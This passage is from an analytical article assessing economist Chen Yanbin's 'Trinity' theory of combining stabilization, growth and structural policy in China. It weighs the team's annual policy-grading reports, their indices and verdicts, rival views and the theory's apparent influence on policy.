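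Economists outside the group have similar doubts about potential output in general. In *西方潜在产出理论离中国实际较远*, Sheng Songcheng, a professor at the China Europe International Business School, and Liu Bin and Jiang Yile, of the central bank's Shanghai headquarters, argue that the usual estimates have trouble identifying structural factors, so an output gap may mix structural and cyclical causes. Chen's method depends on separating the two. Tang Duoduo's *反思潜在产出* (2020) describes a move away from strict estimates of equilibrium towards a looser idea of sustainable growth. Tang thinks China's policymakers already lean this way, with financial stability as an important goal and total debt relative to GDP as an important indicator.

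### Is China's growth steadier?

Chen's main evidence that combined policies work is the steadiness of China's growth. For 1992–2019, he divides the standard deviation of growth by its average and gets 0.25 for China, 0.35 for emerging economies and 0.63 for advanced ones.

This ratio makes growth look more stable in any country that grows fast. China grew by roughly 9.3% a year in this period, so a ratio of 0.25 means that its growth typically varied by about 2.3 percentage points. If advanced economies grew by about 2% a year, their ratio of 0.63 means that their growth varied by only about 1.3 points. In the 2021 paper, the standard deviation of the output gap is also larger in China, at about 3% compared with 1.3% in rich countries, although those data go back to the 1950s and include some of China's most turbulent years.

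China's record during crises gives Chen a better argument. The country's economy grew by more than 9% a year in 1998 and 1999 by his figures, despite the Asian financial crisis, and recovered early after the 2008 crisis. But state-owned banks and controls on foreign capital may explain this just as well. Chen also writes that China has not yet truly combined the three kinds of policy, so it is difficult to credit the combination with these results.

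### Comments and rival theories

At the October 2023 launch, the invited economists praised the theory, and several suggested improvements. CUEB hosted the event while Chen was its vice president, so the praise was to be expected and is less informative than the suggestions. Yang Chunxue, who heads CUEB's academic committee, recommended borrowing modeling methods from real business cycle theory, which explains booms and recessions mainly by changes in productivity. Yang also wanted more attention to the types and goals of structural policy and to trade and capital flows. These suggestions fit the weaknesses described above, which include the lack of a formal model of imbalance and of a clear definition of the optimal structure.

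Mo Wangui, of the central bank's finance institute, agreed with the team's assessment of the economy but called for more work on the boundary between government and market and on how the public's expectations change. Zhang Xiaojing, who directs the finance institute at CASS, said that Chinese theory lagged behind Chinese practice and that the Trinity helped to narrow the gap. Zhang also stressed the importance of structural policy.

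Chen Xiaoliang and Wu, who belong to Chen Yanbin's circle, compare the Trinity with its rivals. They accept that conventional policy is practicable but find it increasingly ineffective. Average US growth fell from 2.70% in 2000–2007 to 1.73% in 2008–2023, and growth in Japan and the euro area fell proportionally more. They are more critical of modern monetary theory, under which the central bank would finance government spending directly and the government would offer a job to everyone willing to work. They expect this to cause high inflation or asset bubbles, and object that displaced workers cannot move freely between jobs that need different skills.

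Chen Xiaoliang and Wu also criticize modern monetary theory because no major economy has put it into practice in about thirty years. Nobody has fully put the Trinity into practice either, though it is much newer, and they rate it as relatively feasible. Their warning about inflation is less pressing in China than it might be elsewhere. In *提高宏观经济政策效率，实现稳增长目标*, Yang Ruilong (2025) describes weak consumption, a long fall in producer prices and a decline in the overall price level.

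Chen dismisses most of the new thinking since 2008 as minor repairs to the old framework. Liu Yuanchun (2022) gives the profession more credit in *大时代下宏观经济学面临的挑战与变革*. He describes new work on financial failure, long stagnation, extreme shocks and digital technology, and thinks some of it could amount to a revolution. Parts of the Trinity have precedents. *金融危机后产出缺口理论的回顾、反思与最新进展* (2016) recommended structural remedies for falling potential output alongside Keynesian ones. Lu Feng, Peng Wensheng, Chen Weidong and colleagues (2024), in *全球变局下的中国宏观经济*, call for fiscal policy, monetary policy and structural reform at the same time. The general advice to combine these policies is therefore widely shared. Chen's distinctive contributions are the potential growth gap and the claim that stabilization policy should respond to it.

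The government has moved in a similar direction. In December 2023, the Communist Party's annual economic conference called for more "consistency" among macroeconomic policies. *宏观政策“三策合一”与潜在增速提升* (Chen, 2024) presents the Trinity as a theoretical basis for this consistency and a guide to the order in which to use the three kinds of policy. The goal also appears in the outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which Xu Shanchang (2026) cites in the commentary *协同有效打好宏观政策“组合拳”*.

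The official concept of policy consistency, however, is much broader than the Trinity. The 2023 conference also applied it to employment, regional and environmental policy, and even to non-economic policies. Chen had limited his theory to three kinds of policy because he thought a wider definition would make coordination harder and less effective.

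## Grading China's macroeconomic policy each year

Chen's team also publishes an annual report that grades the government's macroeconomic policy. The earliest known edition, the 2018 report, covers policy in 2017 and came out more than four years before the main Trinity article. According to the Collaborative Innovation Center, the 2018 report consisted of a main report and six supporting reports, totaling about 80,000 Chinese characters. Liu Wei, then president of Renmin University, called it the only research report in China that evaluated macroeconomic policy systematically.

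The 2018 edition had six tests. The team found that fiscal policy in 2017 was strong but monetary policy was too weak, because money and credit both grew more slowly than the official target of about 12%. It also found that neither policy did enough to raise investment and consumption.

### How the method changed

Chen wrote the 2022 report, which covered policy in 2021, with Liu Zhexi and Chen Xiaoliang, and seven other named researchers contributed. They split the old test of strength and transmission into two, bringing the total to seven tests, and made two larger changes to the method.

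They used the Trinity as the standard for judging policy. In 2018, good coordination had meant that monetary, fiscal, exchange-rate and financial-stability policy, all tools for short-run stability, worked together. In the 2022 edition, it also meant that stabilization policy worked together with growth and structural policy.

The team's other change was to combine figures such as money growth and the budget deficit into indices of policy strength, with 50 as the average for 2000–2020. Earlier editions had judged the strength of policy from the separate figures.

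| Test | Main evidence for 2021 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Growth target of over 6%; potential growth of about 6% | Reasonable |
| Overall results | Growth of 8.1%; output gap and potential growth gap both slightly negative | Good, but the economy weakened in the second half |
| Strength | Monetary index of 45.0; fiscal index of 50.6 | Too weak |
| Transmission | Efficiency index of 49.7, up from 42.4 in early 2020 | Improving, but still low |
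| Room for further action | Government debt of 45.5% of GDP; average reserve requirement of 8.4% | Enough room, especially for interest rate cuts |
| Expectations | Little warning before a cut in reserve requirements | Better, but with too little guidance |
| Coordination | Monetary and fiscal indices both below their 2016–2019 averages | Fairly good, but both policies should have done more |

### Targets and results

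Chen and colleagues approved of the 2021 growth target because it left room for reform and was close to their estimate of potential growth. But 2021 followed a very weak year, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other forecasters already expected growth of more than 8%. If the economy had grown by exactly 6%, the minimum needed to meet the target, average growth for 2020 and 2021 would have been about 4.1%, well below the team's estimate of 5.3% for potential growth over the same two years. The target was a safe minimum, so it is weak evidence of how well the government planned.

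The team judged overall results by financial stability as well as growth. Total debt fell by 6.4 percentage points of GDP in the year to September 2021, and lending outside the regular banking system shrank. But prices of existing homes were lower than a year earlier in 26 of 70 large cities in December, up from 14 in June. The team warned that falling prices and expectations of further falls could reinforce each other and leave more developers short of cash. It based this warning on house prices and a survey of savers, without relying on any estimate of potential growth. The warning was borne out by the long property slump that followed.

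### Was policy too weak?

The monetary index combines eight indicators. Four describe the tools themselves: the growth of money, the growth of total credit, the interest rate banks charge each other for seven-day loans, and the average lending rate after inflation. The other four measure how far policy leaned against the state of the economy. The team first puts all eight on a common scale:

z = (current value − average value) / standard deviation

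It then takes a weighted average. The fiscal index works the same way with 14 indicators, including spending growth, the tax burden and the deficit. The report doesn't give the weights or the number of index points per standard deviation.

The monetary index was 45.2 in 2019 and 45.0 in 2021, while the estimated output gap widened from −0.1% to −0.2%. The team concluded that monetary policy had become weaker just when the economy needed more help. Without the index's weights, nobody outside the team can tell whether a difference of 0.2 points is meaningful.

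The lending rate is better evidence, although the real rate depends on which prices are used. Banks charged about 5.2% on ordinary loans in the first three quarters of 2021, about 0.6 percentage points below the 2016–2019 average. The team subtracted consumer price inflation and got a real rate of 4.63%, almost a point higher than in those years. But producer prices rose by 8.1% in 2021. For a steel company whose own prices rose that fast, the real cost of a loan was about −3%. In real terms, credit was therefore much more expensive for companies that sold to consumers than for many that sold raw materials.

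The case against fiscal policy is stronger, because there is direct evidence that the government supported the economy less than it had intended. It had planned to raise total spending by 4.9%, but spending fell by 1.0%. By the team's broad measure, which includes the government funds that run alongside the regular budget, the deficit was 5.2% of GDP instead of the planned 7.6%. The team attributed the shortfall partly to new outbreaks of Covid-19, which delayed projects, and partly to the wish to limit debt.

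### Where the money went

Chen and colleagues judged how well monetary policy passed through to the economy by tracing money from the central bank to banks, from banks to borrowers, and from borrowers into spending. The central bank kept funds cheap for banks. Banks lent more to industry and services and less to property, whose share of new loans fell by more than 20 percentage points from its 2016–2019 average, to 18.1%. The problem was in the third step, spending by companies and households. Long-term loans to industry grew by about 20% a year, but investment remained weak and company deposits grew by 8.6% a year, compared with 5.4% before the pandemic.

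Rising deposits suggest that many companies had money and didn't want to invest it. The team blamed low returns, barriers that keep private companies out of fields such as health care and education, and low incomes among the households most likely to spend. The rise in deposits is some of the best evidence for the Trinity's claim that easier money cannot solve every shortage of demand, although uncertainty about the pandemic could also explain part of the rise.

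The efficiency index is less convincing. It combines four ratios, which divide GDP by the increase in money, credit, government debt and public spending over the current quarter and the previous five. A higher score is supposed to mean that each unit of stimulus produces more output.

But the ratios also rise when the government does less. Suppose an economy produces 100 trillion yuan while the money supply grows by 20 trillion, a ratio of 5. If the money supply grows by only 10 trillion and output falls to 98 trillion, the ratio rises to 9.8. Policy then appears almost twice as efficient, even though output is lower. In 2021 money growth slowed while output recovered from the pandemic, so the index would probably have risen even if stimulus had worked no better than before. A fairer measure would compare output with what it would have been without the stimulus, but that is much harder to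 estimate.

### Room, guidance and coordination

How much room the government had for further action depends on which debt is counted. By the narrowest measure the team used, government debt fell slightly in 2021, to 45.5% of GDP in September. An IMF forecast that included more of local governments' hidden borrowing showed it rising from 91.7% in 2020 to 96.4% in 2021. The team acknowledged the difference and recommended that the central government, which owed relatively little, do more of the borrowing. It also saw room to lower the reserve requirement, the share of deposits that banks must keep at the central bank. Large banks still had to hold 11.5%, while some small rural banks were already at 5%.

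The team had no index for expectations, so it examined how the central bank prepared the public for a cut in reserve requirements in December 2021. Many people had expected a cut early in the quarter, but central bank officials did not respond to this at a press conference in October. The premier then hinted at a cut on December 3, and the bank announced it on December 6. The team's criticism of how the bank handled this is specific and useful. The team also credited the government's annual targets with guiding expectations well because the economy had met them, but an economy rebounding from a pandemic would have met the growth target anyway.

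The team recommended combining active fiscal policy and slightly loose monetary policy with fairly strict financial regulation to keep new money out of speculation. It thought the government had the right combination in 2021 but had provided too little fiscal and monetary stimulus.

### The Trinity indices

In October 2023 the team, by then at CUEB, released a separate report built around the Trinity indices. CUEB lists four, which cover the strength of policy, the room for further policy, the efficiency of policy and the imbalance of the economic structure. The strength and efficiency indices have the same names as those in the 2022 report, though the team may have changed the details. The 2022 report had used reserve requirements, interest rates and government debt to assess the room for further policy, but had not combined them into a score.

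The structural imbalance index is the most important addition, because imbalances explain so much in the Trinity. CUEB's account of the launch doesn't include a formula for it. The result would depend heavily on the choice of components, since an index dominated by low consumption could differ from one dominated by debt or unequal incomes. The team also runs an online database for the indices.

### Advice on the 2024 growth target

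Chen found that growth in the first three quarters of 2023 was fairly high but that the output gap and potential growth gap were both negative. He proposed a growth target of more than 5% for 2024, compared with "about 5%" in 2023, to signal that the government was serious about growth. He also recommended combining the Trinity with market reforms.

The annual report, *经济恢复发展进程中的宏观政策效应评估*, followed in January 2024. In it, Chen Yanbin, Liu Zhexi, Chen Xiaoliang and colleagues (2024) found that both gaps had narrowed over 2023 as a whole but were still negative. They judged that policy had kept the economy and the financial system stable, but thought that stabilization policy should be stronger and more effective, and that the three kinds of policy should be more consistent with one another. They again advised aiming for growth of more than 5%.

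The government kept its target at about 5%. China's economy then grew by 5% in 2024, as the People's Bank of China (2025) reported in *中国货币政策执行报告*, and by 5% in 2025, according to the bank's February 2026 report. Growth met the government's target but fell just short of Chen's.

This does not settle who was right, because that depends on potential growth. If potential growth was still 5.3% in 2024, the economy grew 0.3 points too slowly and Chen's advice was sound. But he estimated that potential growth fell by about 0.4 points a year between 2010 and 2019. If it kept falling at that pace, it was about 4% in 2024, and the economy grew a full point faster than its potential. This is unlikely, because an overheating economy normally has rising prices, and in 2025 Yang Ruilong described a long fall in producer prices. The fall in prices is therefore better evidence for Chen's call for more stimulus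 than the estimated gaps are.

### Ageing and AI in the reports

The 2024 edition is the latest whose findings are known, and it is unclear whether the team published editions in 2025 and 2026. In earlier editions, the team treated ageing mainly as a cost to the government. In the 2018 report, it expected ageing to leave less room for fiscal policy, and in the 2022 report it cited an IMF forecast that government debt would rise by about 20 percentage points of GDP in five years, partly because of ageing.

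The 2022 report does not list ageing among the causes of weak investment and consumption, although Chen's colleagues had already studied its effect on monetary policy. This may have changed later, since one of the grants supporting the 2024 report is for research on economic policy in an ageing society. AI plays no part in the 2022 grades and appears only in the title of a paper in the reference list.

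### How much the grades can show

A grade based on the two gaps can be no more precise than the estimates of potential growth behind them. Liu Dayu (2025), in the journal 财经研究, tested several ways of estimating China's long-run potential growth, including the band-pass filter that Chen's team used for the potential growth gap in 2021. The largest errors were between 2 and 5 percentage points. Typical errors are presumably smaller, but the gap the team reported for 2021 was only −0.12%. The latest year is also the hardest to estimate with the filter, and it is the year an annual report has to grade.

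Liu's other results are more favorable to Chen. The study, which comes from outside the group, attributes the recent fall in potential growth mainly to a lasting shortage of demand. This agrees with Chen's view that weak demand can damage long-run growth.

The same economists also design both the theory and the test. Chen wants stabilization policy to aim for an output gap of +0.3%, so an economy at its potential would still fall short of his standard. In the three years for which verdicts are known (2017, 2021 and 2023), the team wanted stronger monetary policy or stronger stabilization policy overall. The team may have been right each time, and low inflation in 2021 supports its judgment for that year, but an evaluator who always asks for more stimulus gives the government little help in deciding when to stop. Publishing the weights would let other economists check how much the grades depend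 on the team's choices.

### Contact with policymakers and influence on policy

Besides Chen's symposiums with the premier, his team has worked directly with government departments. CUEB reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, commissioned a major project from the team in 2024 on how changes in the factors of production and the external environment would affect the Chinese economy in the medium and long term. The commission sent a letter of thanks. Team members have completed more than 20 consulting projects and reports for national and city bodies.

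CUEB goes further and describes the 2024 project as an important basis for understanding China's economic situation. A letter of thanks shows that the commission received and valued the work, but not that the work changed any official decision.

In the 2022 report, Chen and colleagues argued more cautiously that the seven kinds of policy set out at the Communist Party's annual economic conference in December 2021 had the same logic as the Trinity. They counted "macro policy" as stabilization policy, kept structural policy as its own category, and counted micro, technology, reform and regional policy as growth policy. They did not say where the seventh, social policy, belonged. The Trinity's three categories are so broad that almost any list of economic policies would fit them, so the match is weak evidence even of agreement.

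Some later policy has matched the team's advice, but that advice was a standard response to weak demand, and the central bank had already begun cutting rates in January 2022, before the team published its report. The team recommended lower interest rates and reserve requirements, and the central bank lowered both in 2024. In March 2026 Chen Changsheng, who helped draft that year's Government Work Report, said that demand was too low, that the central government had relatively little debt and that there was room for further cuts, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Chen Yanbin's team had made similar points four years earlier.

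Chen's more unusual proposals would be a better test of his influence. The 2022 report recommended that the government add the potential growth gap to its policy indicators. Few economists outside his circle use the concept, so if it appeared in an official target, Chen would be the most likely source.
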